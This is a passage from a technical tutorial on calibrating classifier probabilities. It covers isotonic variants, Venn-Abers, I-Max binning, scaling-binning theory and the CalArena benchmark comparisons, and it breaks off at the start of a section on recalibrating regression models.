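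### Centred isotonic regression

Isotonic regression gives the same output to all the scores it merges. Oron and Flournoy (2017), in *Centered Isotonic Regression*, wanted to avoid this in drug trials, where researchers expect every increase in dose to raise the response. Their variant places each merged bin's output at the average score of its examples and joins these points with straight lines.

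In the example with eight points, the two middle bins have average scores of 0.30 and 0.70, so the corrected curve runs through (0.05, 0), (0.30, 0.33), (0.70, 0.67) and (0.95, 1). Scores of 0.15 and 0.45, which both mapped to 0.33 before, now map to 0.13 and 0.46.

Oron and Flournoy also argue that flat steps are biased. If the observed share drops from one score to a higher one although the true frequency rises, chance has made the first share too high, the second too low, or both, and averaging them removes only part of that error.

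The centred curve rises everywhere except possibly at the ends, so it preserves most of the ranking. But its outputs are continuous, so it can't have a distribution-free guarantee like that of histogram binning.

### Venn-Abers calibration

*Venn-Abers calibration* is the Venn calibration of the previous section with isotonic regression instead of fixed bins. Adding the new case as a negative gives p₀, and adding it as a positive gives p₁. Vovk and Petej's original version also retrained the classifier for each label, which would be impractical for a deep network. Vovk and colleagues instead use a frozen classifier and a separate calibration set. Their algorithm computes the possible outputs in advance, so each new case needs only a quick search.

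Suppose a new case has a score of 0.97, above all eight examples. If we add it as a negative, the algorithm merges it with the four examples below it, three of which are positive, so p₀ = 3/5 = 0.6. If we add it as a positive, p₁ = 1. The wide gap between p₀ and p₁ shows how little data there is near this score. Plain isotonic regression would output only the value 1, without this indication of uncertainty.

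As in all Venn calibration, the probability that uses the case's actual label is perfectly calibrated. Adding the case with that label gives n + 1 examples in random order, and each isotonic output equals the share of positives among the examples that receive it. If the case gets an output of 0.6, it is therefore equally likely to be any of the examples with that output, 60% of which are positive. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the argument needs only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the examples is equally likely.

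The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so it doesn't bound the error for the set you have. Useless predictions can also satisfy it. For example, with k positives among n calibration examples, you could ignore the scores and always report k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/(n + 1).

Decisions often need a single probability, and Vovk and colleagues recommend

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

This minimizes the largest possible increase in log loss compared with knowing which of the two to use. For the new case it gives 1/1.4 = 0.71. The merged probability is never exactly 0 or 1, but it no longer has the guarantee.

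In the census experiment, the merged probabilities had a lower log loss than Platt scaling for all six classifiers, and a lower Brier score than isotonic regression. The improvement in Brier score was small. For the logistic regression classifier, it fell from 0.442 to 0.438, on a scale where always predicting 0.5 scores 1.

### Choosing bins for many classes

With many classes, uniform-mass bins can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. Suppose you calibrate each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes separately, using 25,000 images and 15 bins. Each class has about 25 positive examples, but each bin holds about 1,667 images. Even if all 25 positives are in the top bin, its output is only 0.015. A class with a predicted probability near 1 and one with a much lower probability can both land in the top bin and get similar outputs.

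Patel and colleagues' method, *I-Max*, chooses the boundaries that maximize the *mutual information* between bin and label:

I(Y; bin) = H(Y) − H(Y | bin)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, a measure of how uncertain it is, and H(Y | bin) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the bin. The first term is fixed. The second is the refinement error under the log loss, so I-Max looks for the bins that lose the least refinement. It works as follows:

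1. Start with any set of boundaries.
2. Compute the average of the network's own probabilities in each bin.
3. Move each boundary to the probability at which the averages of the two neighbouring bins give the same expected log loss. Between bins with averages of 0.2 and 0.6, this is 0.39.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the boundaries settle, then set each bin's output to its observed share of positives.

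Steps 2 and 3 use no labels and treat the network's probabilities as roughly correct. The boundaries end up close together where the label is most uncertain.

The method can also share one set of bins among all classes. With 1,000 calibration images, each class has only about one positive example. Merging the classes gives a million pairs of scores and labels, including 1,000 positives. These are the results for an Inception-ResNet on ImageNet:

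| Bins | Calibration images | Accuracy | Top-label ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | none | 80.3% | 0.036 | 0.84 |
| Uniform-mass, one set per class | 25,000 | 7.8% | 0.061 | 3.60 |
| Equal-width, one set per class | 25,000 | 78.5% | 0.055 | 1.52 |
| Equal-width, shared | 1,000 | 80.1% | 0.028 | 1.27 |
| I-Max, one set per class | 25,000 | 80.3% | 0.033 | 0.85 |
| I-Max, shared | 1,000 | 80.2% | 0.020 | 0.79 |

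Much of the improvement in ECE came from sharing one fit across classes. With 1,000 images, isotonic regression had an ECE of 0.126 when Patel and colleagues fitted it to each class separately and 0.021 when they shared the fit, almost as good as I-Max. The choice of boundaries mattered more for the log loss, as the two shared versions in the table show.

Sharing bins assumes that all classes need the same correction. If the network is overconfident about cats and underconfident about dogs, a shared bin averages the two errors. On the house-number dataset SVHN, where some digits are three times as common as others, Patel and colleagues shared bins only among classes of similar frequency. I-Max had a lower classwise error than temperature scaling there, but a higher top-label ECE (0.016 against 0.011). Patel and colleagues also don't rescale the corrected probabilities, so they may not add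 up to one.

### Assumptions and guarantees

All these methods assume that calibration examples and later cases come from the same distribution. Beyond that, they differ as follows:

| Method | Further assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-mass bins, fixed B | None | Bound on the error of every bin |
| BBQ | One of the candidates fits well | None proved |
| Isotonic regression | Frequency never falls as the score rises (needed for refinement) | Calibration error goes to zero as n grows |
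| Centred isotonic regression | Frequency rises steadily between bin centres | No distribution-free bound |
| Venn-Abers | Same as isotonic regression | One of two probabilities is perfectly calibrated, on average over calibration sets |
| I-Max with shared bins | Network's probabilities are roughly right, and classes need the same correction | None proved |

Only the bound by Gupta and Ramdas, in the first row, gives a number for ε before you see any test data. The other methods need a separate test set to check how well they worked. I-Max is the easiest to test because it has few distinct outputs, so the Hoeffding margin from the section on measurement applies to each one. The margin also applies to isotonic regression if the software outputs the steps. Many implementations interpolate between the steps, which makes the outputs continuous, and even without interpolation the smallest bins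 may contain too few test examples for a useful margin.

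## Fitting a curve first and binning it afterwards

A smooth correction needs few calibration examples, but nobody can bound its error without making assumptions. Histogram binning has a bound but needs many examples, because each bin's output depends only on the labels in that bin. Kumar and colleagues combined the two in the *scaling-binning calibrator*, which splits the calibration set into three parts:

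1. On the first part, fit a smooth function g to the scores and labels, for example by Platt scaling. (They minimize the squared error instead of the log loss.)
2. Apply g to the second part and place B uniform-mass bins on the fitted values.
3. Apply g to the third part and compute the mean fitted value in each bin.
4. For every later input, compute g, find the bin, and output that bin's mean.

An increasing curve keeps the scores in the same order, so uniform-mass bins on the fitted values group the examples as uniform-mass bins on the original scores would. The method therefore differs from histogram binning only in that each bin outputs the mean fitted value instead of the mean label.

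Steps 2 and 3 don't use labels, so if labels are scarce, you can use them all to fit the curve and run the other two steps on unlabelled inputs.

### One bin in numbers

Here are ten invented examples that fall into the same bin:

| Fitted value | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

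Histogram binning outputs the share of positives, 0.80. Scaling-binning outputs the mean fitted value, 0.65.

If the curve is right, the true frequency in this bin is about 0.65, and the eight positives are due to chance. A label is either 0 or 1, so its variance is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.23, and the mean of ten labels has a standard deviation of 0.15. The fitted values have a variance of only 0.0006, so their mean has a standard deviation of 0.008. Histogram binning would need about 3,800 labels in this bin to be as precise as the mean of ten fitted values.

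The curve also has an error, but that error depends on all the labels in the first part, not just the few in one bin. If the curve has the wrong shape and the true frequency is 0.80, scaling-binning will keep giving 0.65 no matter how many examples you add.

The same comparison works for all the bins together. Let bin j have width w_j and contain a share p_j of the inputs, so that about n·p_j of n examples fall into it. A label has a variance of at most 1/4, so the squared error of the mean label is at most 1/(4n·p_j) on average. Weighting this by p_j gives a bound of 1/(4n) per bin, or B/(4n) for all B bins. Fitted values within an interval of width w_j have a variance of at most w_j²/4, so averaging them instead of the labels gives a bound of w_j²/(4n) per bin. The widths add up to 1, so their squares add up to at most 1, and the total is at most 1/(4n) for any number of bins.

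### The theorem

Let G be the family of curves, CE the ℓ2 calibration error and h the finished model. Kumar and colleagues prove that for any failure probability δ there is a constant c such that, with

n ≥ c · (B log B + (log B)/ε²)

calibration examples, the finished model satisfies

CE(h)² ≤ 2 · (min over g in G of CE(g)²) + ε²

with probability at least 1 − δ. Apart from constants and logarithms, the method therefore needs B + 1/ε² examples, while histogram binning needs B/ε². For ε = 0.02, the difference is large:

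| Bins | Scaling-binning, B + 1/ε² | Histogram binning, B/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,510 | 25,000 |
| 100 | 2,600 | 250,000 |

The proof follows the steps of the method:

1. All one-to-one functions of the score have the same refinement error, so a curve whose squared error is close to the lowest in the family also has close to the lowest calibration error. The difference shrinks like 1/n.
2. With about B log B examples, each bin contains between half and twice its intended share of the inputs.
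3. With unlimited data, binning the curve could only lower its calibration error, by the argument from Jensen's inequality in the section on measurement.
4. With limited data, the bin means are slightly off, but the sum over the bins above shows that this error doesn't grow with B, apart from a logarithm.

Together these steps show that CE(h) is at most the lowest calibration error in the family plus a small multiple of ε. The factor of 2 appears only when Kumar and colleagues square this bound and simplify. If the best curve has an error of 0.03 and ε is tiny, the theorem as stated allows an error of 0.042, but the proof gives a bound close to 0.03.

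The theorem assumes that the calibration examples and later cases are independent draws from the same distribution, and it makes four assumptions about the curves:

- The family has a fixed, finite number of parameters.
- Every curve in it is one-to-one.
- One setting of the parameters is best, and the fit converges to it as the data grow.
- The expected loss is smooth in the parameters and curves upwards in every direction at the best setting. A small change in the parameters also changes the outputs only a little.

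Platt scaling with a nonzero slope satisfies the first two conditions. Isotonic regression satisfies neither, because its number of steps grows with the data and it gives many scores the same output.

Nobody can use the theorem to calculate how many examples a particular problem needs. The analysis of the curve fit holds only for large enough n, and the proof covers smaller samples by making c larger, so c depends on the unknown distribution as well as on δ. Kumar and colleagues list a version with explicit constants as an open problem.

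### When the curve has the wrong shape

The theorem compares the finished model with the best curve in the family, and that curve may be poor. Gupta and Ramdas object that on some distributions every one-to-one scaling function is badly calibrated, which follows from the impossibility result of Gupta and colleagues. With the pool of a trillion coin-toss labels from the section on histogram binning, the best smooth curve stays near 0.5, where its calibration error is 0.5. The theorem's upper bound on the finished model's error is then √(2 × 0.25) = 0.71. This bound is uninformative, because a model that always outputs 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5.

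A model can still be well calibrated when the bound is empty. In this example, each bin outputs about 0.5 and about half its labels are positive, so the finished model is almost perfectly calibrated. Binning has averaged out errors that the curve could not correct.

Kumar and colleagues tested a milder version of this on artificial data. They spread the scores evenly between 0.25 and 0.75 and randomly set the true frequency at each score to 0.02 above or 0.02 below a smooth curve. A smooth fit cannot follow these jumps, so its squared calibration error is at least about 0.02² = 0.0004. With 3,000 examples and ten bins, the squared error of the curve alone was 5.2 times that of scaling-binning. Kumar and colleagues note that the curve alone does better in other cases.

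Binning doesn't help if the curve is wrong in the same direction across a whole bin. Suppose the true frequency is 0.2 for the middle half of the scores and 0.8 for the lowest and highest quarters. The best Platt curve is then nearly flat at 0.5. With four bins, scaling-binning outputs about 0.5 in each, which is wrong by about 0.3. Histogram binning would learn the correct frequencies.

Kumar and colleagues answer that you can at least detect such an error, because the finished model has only B outputs. In the example with four bins, 100 test examples per bin give a Hoeffding margin of 0.16, which is small enough to reveal a gap of 0.3. To detect smaller errors, the debiased estimator needs about √B/E² test examples. If the model fails the test, you can collect more data or try a different family of curves. You can also keep the bins and replace each bin's mean fitted value with its mean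 label, which turns the method back into histogram binning.

*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) calibrates language models by binning the fitted values of a logistic regression, and its guarantee includes a term ν that depends on how well the regression fits. For a tolerance of 0.15, the guarantee requires about 250 examples per bin if ν = 0 and more than 1,000 if ν = 0.1.

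### The experiments of 2019

Kumar and colleagues compared scaling-binning with histogram binning on CIFAR-10, using a VGG16 network that was 93.1% accurate. They drew 1,000 calibration images at random from a set of 10,000, corrected the predicted probabilities for each of the ten classes separately, and measured the classwise calibration error on all 10,000. They repeated this 100 times. With 100 bins per class, scaling-binning had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning.

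On ImageNet, they corrected only the confidence, again with 1,000 images, and measured the error on 50,000. With 100 bins, scaling-binning's error was nearly five times lower. The graphs show squared errors, and it isn't clear from the paper whether the reductions reported for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also refer to the squares. If they do, the errors themselves were about 19% lower on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 times lower on ImageNet.

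With 1,000 images and 100 bins, each bin contains only ten images, as in the worked example, so histogram binning is bound to do badly. Gupta and Ramdas recommend five bins for this many examples. With five bins, the two methods had similar errors on ImageNet, and scaling-binning was better from ten bins upwards. For the confidence on CIFAR-10, histogram binning was better with few bins, and scaling-binning was better only above 30 bins. Kumar and colleagues suspect that such an accurate network left little to correct, and they advise trying both methods.

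The main advantage of scaling-binning is therefore that it can use many bins, which preserves more of the differences between scores. Among versions with a classwise calibration error of at most 0.02 on CIFAR-10, the best scaling-binning model had a 9% lower mean squared error than the best histogram-binning model.

These experiments used the same 1,000 images for all three steps because this worked better than splitting the images among them. The theorem applies only when the images are split.

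They also checked the theorem on artificial data where the true frequencies followed a curve from the fitted family:

| Change | Squared error, histogram binning | Squared error, scaling-binning |
|---|---|---|
| From 1,000 to 2,000 examples, with 10 bins | 2.00 times lower | 1.98 times lower |
| From 5 to 20 bins, with 2,000 examples | 3.71 times higher | 2% lower (margin of error 7%) |

Both rows agree with the theory, but the test used a curve of the right shape, which is the most favourable case for scaling-binning.

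None of these experiments shows that, on real data, binning a fitted curve works better than using the curve directly. The method still appears in later comparisons, such as *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) and the *CalArena* benchmark by Berta and colleagues, where smooth corrections did better than binning.

### What binning costs in squared error

Binning a curve makes its error measurable, but it also removes the differences between scores in the same bin. To find the cost, let S be the output of a perfectly calibrated curve and M the mean output in its bin. The Brier score after binning is

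E[(M − Y)²] = E[(S − Y)²] + E[(M − S)²] + 2·E[(M − S)(S − Y)]

The last term is zero because the labels of inputs with output S average exactly S. The Brier score therefore rises by E[(M − S)²], which is the variance of the scores within the bins.

Replacing each calibrated score with its bin's average raises the expected Brier score by the variance of the scores within the bins. For scores spread evenly over a bin of width w, that variance is w²/12, so with ten equal-width bins the increase is 0.1²/12 ≈ 0.0008. A calibrated model with outputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 has a Brier score of 0.167, so binning makes it only 0.5% worse.

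The next table compares this loss with the noise in the bin outputs for 1,000 calibration examples, true frequencies spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a Platt curve of the right shape. The last two columns show how far the Brier score is above that of a perfect correction. For scaling-binning, the noise comes almost entirely from fitting the curve, and it is at most 0.0005 by the earlier bound of d/(4n) for d parameters.

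| Bins | Cost of merging scores | Histogram binning, total | Scaling-binning, total at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 | 0.0038 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 | 0.0013 |
| 20 | 0.0002 | 0.0035 | 0.0007 |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.0167 | 0.0005 |

Histogram binning works best with ten bins, the cube root of 1,000, while scaling-binning keeps improving as bins are added. However, going from 10 to 100 bins lowers the Brier score by only 0.0008 and triples the number of test examples the debiased estimator needs.

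Sun and colleagues compare how quickly the two methods improve with more data. If the curve has the right shape and B grows in proportion to n, the total for scaling-binning shrinks roughly like 1/n, so eight times as much data reduces it to about an eighth. For histogram binning with the best number of bins, the total shrinks like n^(−2/3), so the same increase in data reduces it only to a quarter.

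For a model that isn't calibrated, the cost can be different. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (2008), derived an exact formula for weather forecasts. Replacing each forecast with its bin's mean changes the Brier score by

2 · (covariance of forecast and outcome within bins) − (variance of forecasts within bins)

For a calibrated model, the covariance equals the variance, which gives the earlier result. But if the true frequency rises less than half as fast as the forecast within the bins, the change is negative, so binning improves the score. In their example of 4,928 forecasts of whether the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than usual, the Brier score was 0.19 without binning and up to 25% higher with very few bins.

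Binning never reduces the refinement error, however. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) prove that binning raises this error by the variance of the true frequencies within the bins, whether or not the model is calibrated. They also give a corresponding result for other proper scoring rules, such as the log loss.

Uniform-mass bins can raise the Brier score by much more than 0.0008 if a network is very confident. Suppose a calibrated model gives 55% of inputs a probability near 0 and the other 45% a probability near 1. With ten bins, the sixth contains equal numbers of both and outputs 0.5 for all of them. This raises the Brier score by 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, thirty times the increase with evenly spread scores. Equal-width bins would keep the two groups apart, but most of them would be nearly empty, which makes the calibration error hard to verify. Kumar and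 colleagues therefore suggest looking for bins that are narrow but still contain enough examples. Here, moving one boundary into the gap between the groups would be enough. The sixth bin would then hold 5% of the inputs and the seventh 15%, which is still balanced enough for the debiased estimator.

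## Choosing a correction for a classifier

Researchers who propose a correction usually test it on a few datasets, with their own settings and measures. In *CalArena*, published in May 2026, Berta and colleagues compared most of the methods from the previous sections under the same conditions. They collected stored predictions for 1,791 pairings of a trained classifier with a dataset. For each pairing, they fitted every correction on the same calibration examples and scored it on the same test examples.

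| Group | Classifiers | Pairs with two classes | Pairs with more classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical tabular | Logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees, two neural networks | 832 | 520 |
| Advanced tabular | Pretrained models for tables, recent deep networks | 314 | 84 |
| Vision | Convolutional networks, vision transformers | 13 | 20 |
| ImageNet | Convolutional networks, vision transformers | none | 8 |

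### Improvement in Brier score

Their measure is the test set's Brier score before the correction minus its Brier score after it. Let f be the classifier, g the correction and g∘f the corrected classifier. Splitting both scores into squared calibration error CE² and refinement error R gives

improvement = [CE(f)² − CE(g∘f)²] − [R(g∘f) − R(f)]

The second bracket is never negative, because no correction can reduce the refinement error. Apart from test-set noise, a positive improvement therefore means that the squared calibration error has fallen by at least that amount. A negative improvement can mean either that the calibration error has risen or that it has fallen by less than the refinement error has risen.

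In the ten-case example from the first section, replacing the outputs with the actual class frequencies improves the score by 0.195, while replacing them with the base rates improves it by only 0.07. The ECE would be the same after either correction.

The improvement can be computed without estimating a calibration error, so it doesn't depend on a choice of bins. It also can't exceed CE(f)², so a well-calibrated classifier has little to gain from any correction. Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score to the log loss because a single confident mistake can make the log loss infinite.

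### Winrates

A few badly calibrated classifiers can dominate an average improvement, so Berta and colleagues use *winrates* for their main rankings. A method's winrate on one pair is the share of its competitors that it beats, counting the uncorrected classifier as a competitor. A method that beats 12 of 19 competitors has a winrate of 0.63. They then average the winrates over all the pairs in a group.

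Winrates don't measure how large each win is, so it helps to look at average improvement too, which can rank corrections differently. On classical tabular data with more than two classes, CatBoost (a boosted-tree classifier, used here as a correction) had the largest average improvement, 0.0065. Structured matrix scaling averaged 0.0063 but had a clearly higher winrate.

### Results for two classes

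Averaged over the three groups, quadratic scaling had the highest winrate, followed by Platt scaling on the logits and beta calibration. Spline calibration came fourth. It fits a smooth curve made of cubic pieces and penalizes curvature. The table gives average improvements in Brier score, where negative numbers mean that the correction did harm:

| Method | Classical tabular | Advanced tabular | Vision |
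|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.0036 | 0.0025 | 0.0321 |
| Platt, on logits | 0.0030 | 0.0025 | 0.0339 |
| Beta | 0.0034 | 0.0025 | 0.0317 |
| Spline | 0.0035 | 0.0022 | 0.0285 |
| Temperature | 0.0024 | 0.0014 | 0.0281 |
| Venn-Abers | 0.0028 | 0.0016 | 0.0348 |
| Isotonic | 0.0023 | 0.0015 | 0.0302 |
| Centred isotonic | 0.0030 | 0.0021 | 0.0260 |
| BBQ | 0.0010 | 0.0002 | 0.0069 |
| Equal-width bins | 0.0008 | −0.0002 | 0.0036 |
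| Scaling-binning | −0.0032 | −0.0025 | 0.0284 |
| Uniform-mass bins | −0.0044 | −0.0030 | 0.0260 |

On classical tabular data, correction made little difference: the best method had a win rate of about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for no correction. On advanced tabular models, quadratic, beta and spline calibration had win rates above 0.7, while the uncorrected models stayed below 0.5. Vision networks gained about ten times as much as the tabular models. Platt scaling had a win rate above 0.8 on these networks, compared with below 0.2 for no correction.

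The average gains on tabular data have wide margins of error (0.0036 ± 0.0039 for quadratic scaling on the classical models) because the datasets differ widely. Ranking the methods within each dataset gives a clearer answer. *Structured Matrix Scaling* ranks them by log loss on 104 classical datasets, and quadratic scaling was significantly better than temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and no correction. With few calibration examples, it was about as good as temperature and Platt scaling, and it became better than both as the calibration set grew.

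Platt scaling works much better on logits than on probabilities. On the vision networks, applying it to probabilities improved the Brier score by only 0.0108, a third of the improvement from applying it to logits.

### Results for more than two classes

| Method | Classical tabular | Advanced tabular | Vision | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix | 0.0063 | 0.0002 | 0.0517 | not run |
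| Structured vector | 0.0052 | 0.0002 | 0.0480 | 0.0033 |
| Vector, no penalty | 0.0050 | 0.0000 | 0.0483 | 0.0000 |
| Spline, one per class | 0.0052 | 0.0003 | 0.0439 | not run |
| Platt, one per class | 0.0050 | 0.0000 | 0.0452 | 0.0011 |
| Temperature | 0.0041 | −0.0002 | 0.0409 | 0.0032 |
| Ensemble temperature | 0.0042 | 0.0000 | 0.0406 | 0.0042 |
| Matrix, no penalty | −0.0004 | −0.0006 | −0.1012 | not run |
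| Isotonic, one per class | 0.0045 | −0.0006 | 0.0416 | −0.0146 |
| BBQ, one per class | 0.0000 | −0.0027 | 0.0089 | not run |
| Uniform-mass bins, one set per class | −0.0439 | −0.0181 | −0.0510 | −0.6506 |

Structured matrix scaling had the best average winrate over the first three groups. Its winrate was nearly 0.95 on the vision networks, where it also raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Structured vector scaling, the version without off-diagonal entries, came second. Matrix scaling without a penalty has nearly the same parameters as structured matrix scaling but made the vision networks much worse, so the improvement depends on the penalty.

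On the advanced tabular models, no method improved the Brier score by more than 0.0003 on average. Either these models were already well calibrated, or they had errors that none of the methods could find.

Correcting each class separately works well only when there are few classes. On classical tabular data with three classes, spline calibration beat structured matrix scaling more often than not, but adding datasets with four, five and six classes reversed this result. Of the five class-by-class corrections tested on ImageNet, only Platt scaling improved the Brier score, and it did worse than temperature scaling, which has a single parameter.

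*Ensemble temperature scaling* performed best on ImageNet, with a win rate of almost 1. It outputs a weighted average of the temperature-scaled probabilities, the original probabilities and a uniform distribution, and fits the weights together with the temperature. Structured vector scaling improved the log loss more, by 0.041 compared with 0.026 for ensemble temperature scaling.

Berta and colleagues also tried general-purpose classifiers as corrections, training boosted trees to predict the class from the original probabilities. Methods designed for calibration usually did better. On classical tabular data with two classes, CatBoost improved when they limited its trees to a depth of three or forced the corrected probability to rise with the original one, and it did best with both constraints.

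### Why binning looks better on the ECE

The ranking of the binning methods depends heavily on the measure. These are their places among the 20 competitors for two classes, with quadratic scaling for comparison. Each cell lists classical tabular, advanced tabular and vision, in that order:

| Method | Place by Brier improvement | Place by 15-bin ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-mass bins | 20, 20, 14 | 1, 3, 15 |
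| Equal-width bins | 16, 18, 19 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Scaling-binning | 19, 19, 10 | 3, 1, 7 |
| BBQ | 15, 15, 17 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Quadratic | 1, 1, 4 | 13, 7, 12 |

On classical tabular data, uniform-mass bins lowered the ECE by 0.024, more than any other method, but made the Brier score worse by 0.0044. If the calibration really improved, the refinement error, which the ECE doesn't measure, must have risen by more than 0.0044. ImageNet is an extreme example, where uniform-mass bins lowered the top-label ECE by 0.028 but reduced the accuracy by 74 percentage points.

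The Kuiper measure, which doesn't use bins, gives some reason to doubt the improvement. On the two tabular groups, uniform-mass bins and scaling-binning both scored slightly worse on this measure than no correction, though the differences were within the margin of error.

Berta and colleagues conclude that smooth corrections are better than binning. Results on tabular data support this, since centred isotonic regression, which removes the flat steps, did better than the ordinary version. But on the vision networks, ordinary isotonic regression had a slightly larger average improvement. Uniform-mass bins and scaling-binning also helped the two-class vision networks considerably, so even a coarse correction is much better than none when a network is badly calibrated.

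### Guarantees against better predictions

Comparing scaling-binning with Platt scaling shows roughly how much the binning step increases the Brier score: 0.0062 on classical tabular data, 0.0050 on advanced tabular data and 0.0055 on vision. These increases are several times the 0.0008 calculated in the previous section for ten bins and evenly spread scores, perhaps because real scores often cluster near 0 and 1. On tabular data, the increase is larger than the benefit of Platt scaling.

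Kumar and colleagues expected binning to do little harm only if there are many bins. *CalArena* used ten bins for histogram binning regardless of the size of the calibration set, so it doesn't show how well binning works when the number of bins is chosen carefully. The theory of Sun and colleagues applies directly here, because their combined risk differs from the Brier score only by a constant. The disadvantage of histogram binning should therefore shrink with more data if the number of bins also grows.

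The results for many classes also provide little evidence about binning only the confidence, which you would do to get a guarantee for the top label. *CalArena* gave every class its own bins and didn't include I-Max, which was designed to avoid the resulting loss of accuracy.

More fundamentally, an average over many datasets doesn't guarantee anything about a single network. The average shows that Platt scaling usually helps, but a hospital needs to know whether it helped the network it uses. The distribution-free bound for uniform-mass bins applies to that network, as long as new patients come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

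However, the bound is loose. With 5,000 examples and ten bins, it allows an error of up to 0.073 in every bin. The leading smooth methods lowered the measured ECE of the two-class tabular models by only about 0.01, so many of these models probably had errors far below any limit the bound could guarantee.

A verified bound on calibration error is worth the detail lost by binning when people have to rely on each stated probability and their decisions don't need fine distinctions. If a clinic assigns patients to five risk categories and treats everyone in a category alike, five bins with the same boundaries discard nothing it would use. But merging scores removes distinctions the clinic needs if it wants to offer 30 available appointments to the patients at highest risk, or if its treatment threshold keeps changing.

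More calibration data makes the choice easier. With 50,000 examples, the bound for 50 bins is 0.059, which is tighter than the bound for ten bins with 5,000 examples. If the scores are spread smoothly, using five times as many bins also reduces the loss from merging scores to about a twenty-fifth.

### Limits and a conflicting comparison

*CalArena* ran every method with fixed settings, which puts methods that need tuning at a disadvantage. The two-class vision results come from only three datasets, and five of the 13 pairs are CIFAR-10 networks with the ten classes regrouped into animals and machines. The comparison includes no language models; next-word prediction involves so many classes that only a few of the methods could run. The Brier score covers the whole probability vector, so the ranking might be different for top-label calibration alone.

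Berta and colleagues invented two of the winning methods, quadratic and structured matrix scaling. They published the benchmark's code and the predictions, so others can check the results. There is little sign that they tuned their penalties to the benchmark. In *Structured Matrix Scaling*, they searched for better penalty settings on 33 tabular datasets, found that the tuned settings gave no clear benefit on another 32, and kept the simple defaults.

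Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, reached partly different conclusions. They tested five corrections on 21 classifiers for tabular data with two classes:

| Method | Average change in log loss | Share of cases with lower log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Venn-Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% |
| Beta | −13.7% | 67.1% |
| Platt | −9.8% | 49.8% |

Isotonic regression slightly raised the average log loss. Both studies support beta calibration, and both found that strong tabular models gain little from correction. According to Manokhin and Grønhaug, the best models in their test, such as TabICL and CatBoost, seldom benefited from any.

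The disagreement over Venn-Abers calibration is partly due to the choice of measure. In *CalArena*, Venn-Abers ranked ninth by Brier score on classical tabular data but fourth by log loss, ahead of beta calibration. Manokhin and Grønhaug's weak result for Platt scaling would be less surprising if they applied it to probabilities, because that also worked poorly in *CalArena*.

The two studies also make different comparisons. *CalArena* corrects a finished classifier. Manokhin and Grønhaug took the calibration examples out of the training data, so their corrected classifiers were trained on fewer examples than the uncorrected ones. The smaller training set may therefore have caused part of the harm they observed. Their comparison is more relevant to anyone who hasn't trained the model yet, because labels used for calibration aren't available for training.

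### A decision procedure

1. Set the test set aside. Compare the candidates below by cross-validation on the calibration set, using the Brier score, and include "no correction" among them. With a strong tabular model it may well win.
2. Decide whether you need a bound on the error of every output before you see any test data. If so, use uniform-mass bins and choose their number from the formula for ε. Ten bins with a tolerance of 0.05 and α = 0.1 need about 10,600 calibration examples. With more than two classes, bin only the confidence and keep the network's predicted class.
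3. If you have too few examples for that, but can test the finished model on separate data, use scaling-binning and verify each of its outputs. Store the smooth scores as well if you need to rank cases.
4. If you don't need a bound and have two classes, let the size of the calibration set decide. By the earlier bound of d/(4n), each fitted parameter can add up to 0.0025 to the Brier score with 100 examples, as much as the best methods gained on advanced tabular models. With so few examples, use temperature scaling, or Platt scaling on the logits if one class is clearly favoured. With 1,000 or more, the added error is at most 0.00025 per parameter, so try quadratic, beta and spline calibration.
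5. With three to about a hundred classes, start with structured matrix scaling. A small calibration set is no reason to avoid it, because its penalty adapts to n. On 65 tabular datasets, Berta and colleagues found that it had the best average rank whatever the number of classes or calibration examples. With only three classes, also try one spline per class.
6. With around 1,000 classes, use ensemble temperature scaling if you care most about the Brier score, and structured vector scaling if you care most about the log loss.
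7. If the correction must not change the predicted class, use temperature or ensemble temperature scaling. This matters especially in image segmentation, where the network classifies every pixel. Kirscher and colleagues found that flexible corrections could shift the boundaries of a segmented brain tumour, and they developed more flexible corrections that keep every prediction.
8. Fit the chosen method on the whole calibration set and run the check from the section on measurement once, on the test set.

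## Recalibrating a regression model

A regression model that expresses uncertainty predicts a distribution, so recalibration has to adjust every quantile. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) does this with a single increasing function, and the method works for any such model.

Let F_x(y) be the predicted probability that the outcome for input x is at most y. The inverse function, F_x⁻¹(p), gives the predicted p-quantile. The model is *quantile calibrated* if

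P(Y ≤ F_X⁻¹(p)) = p for every p between 0 and 1

If a regression model is calibrated, 80% of outcomes fall between its predicted 10% and 90% quantiles. This only has to hold on average over all inputs, so the requirement is weaker than it sounds, as the next section explains.

Equivalently, a model is quantile calibrated if the values F_X(Y) are spread evenly between 0 and 1, where F_X(Y) is the predicted probability of a value at or below the actual outcome. For example, if the forecast is a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, an outcome of 113 gives F_X(Y) = 0.90. If the predicted distributions are too narrow, too many of these values are close to 0 or 1.

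A model that always predicts the overall distribution of outcomes is calibrated but useless, like a classifier that always outputs the base rate. Forecasts must also be sharp, meaning narrow. Kuleshov and colleagues measure sharpness by the average predicted variance.

### The algorithm

1. Run the frozen model on the n calibration examples and compute the position u_i = F(y_i) of each outcome.
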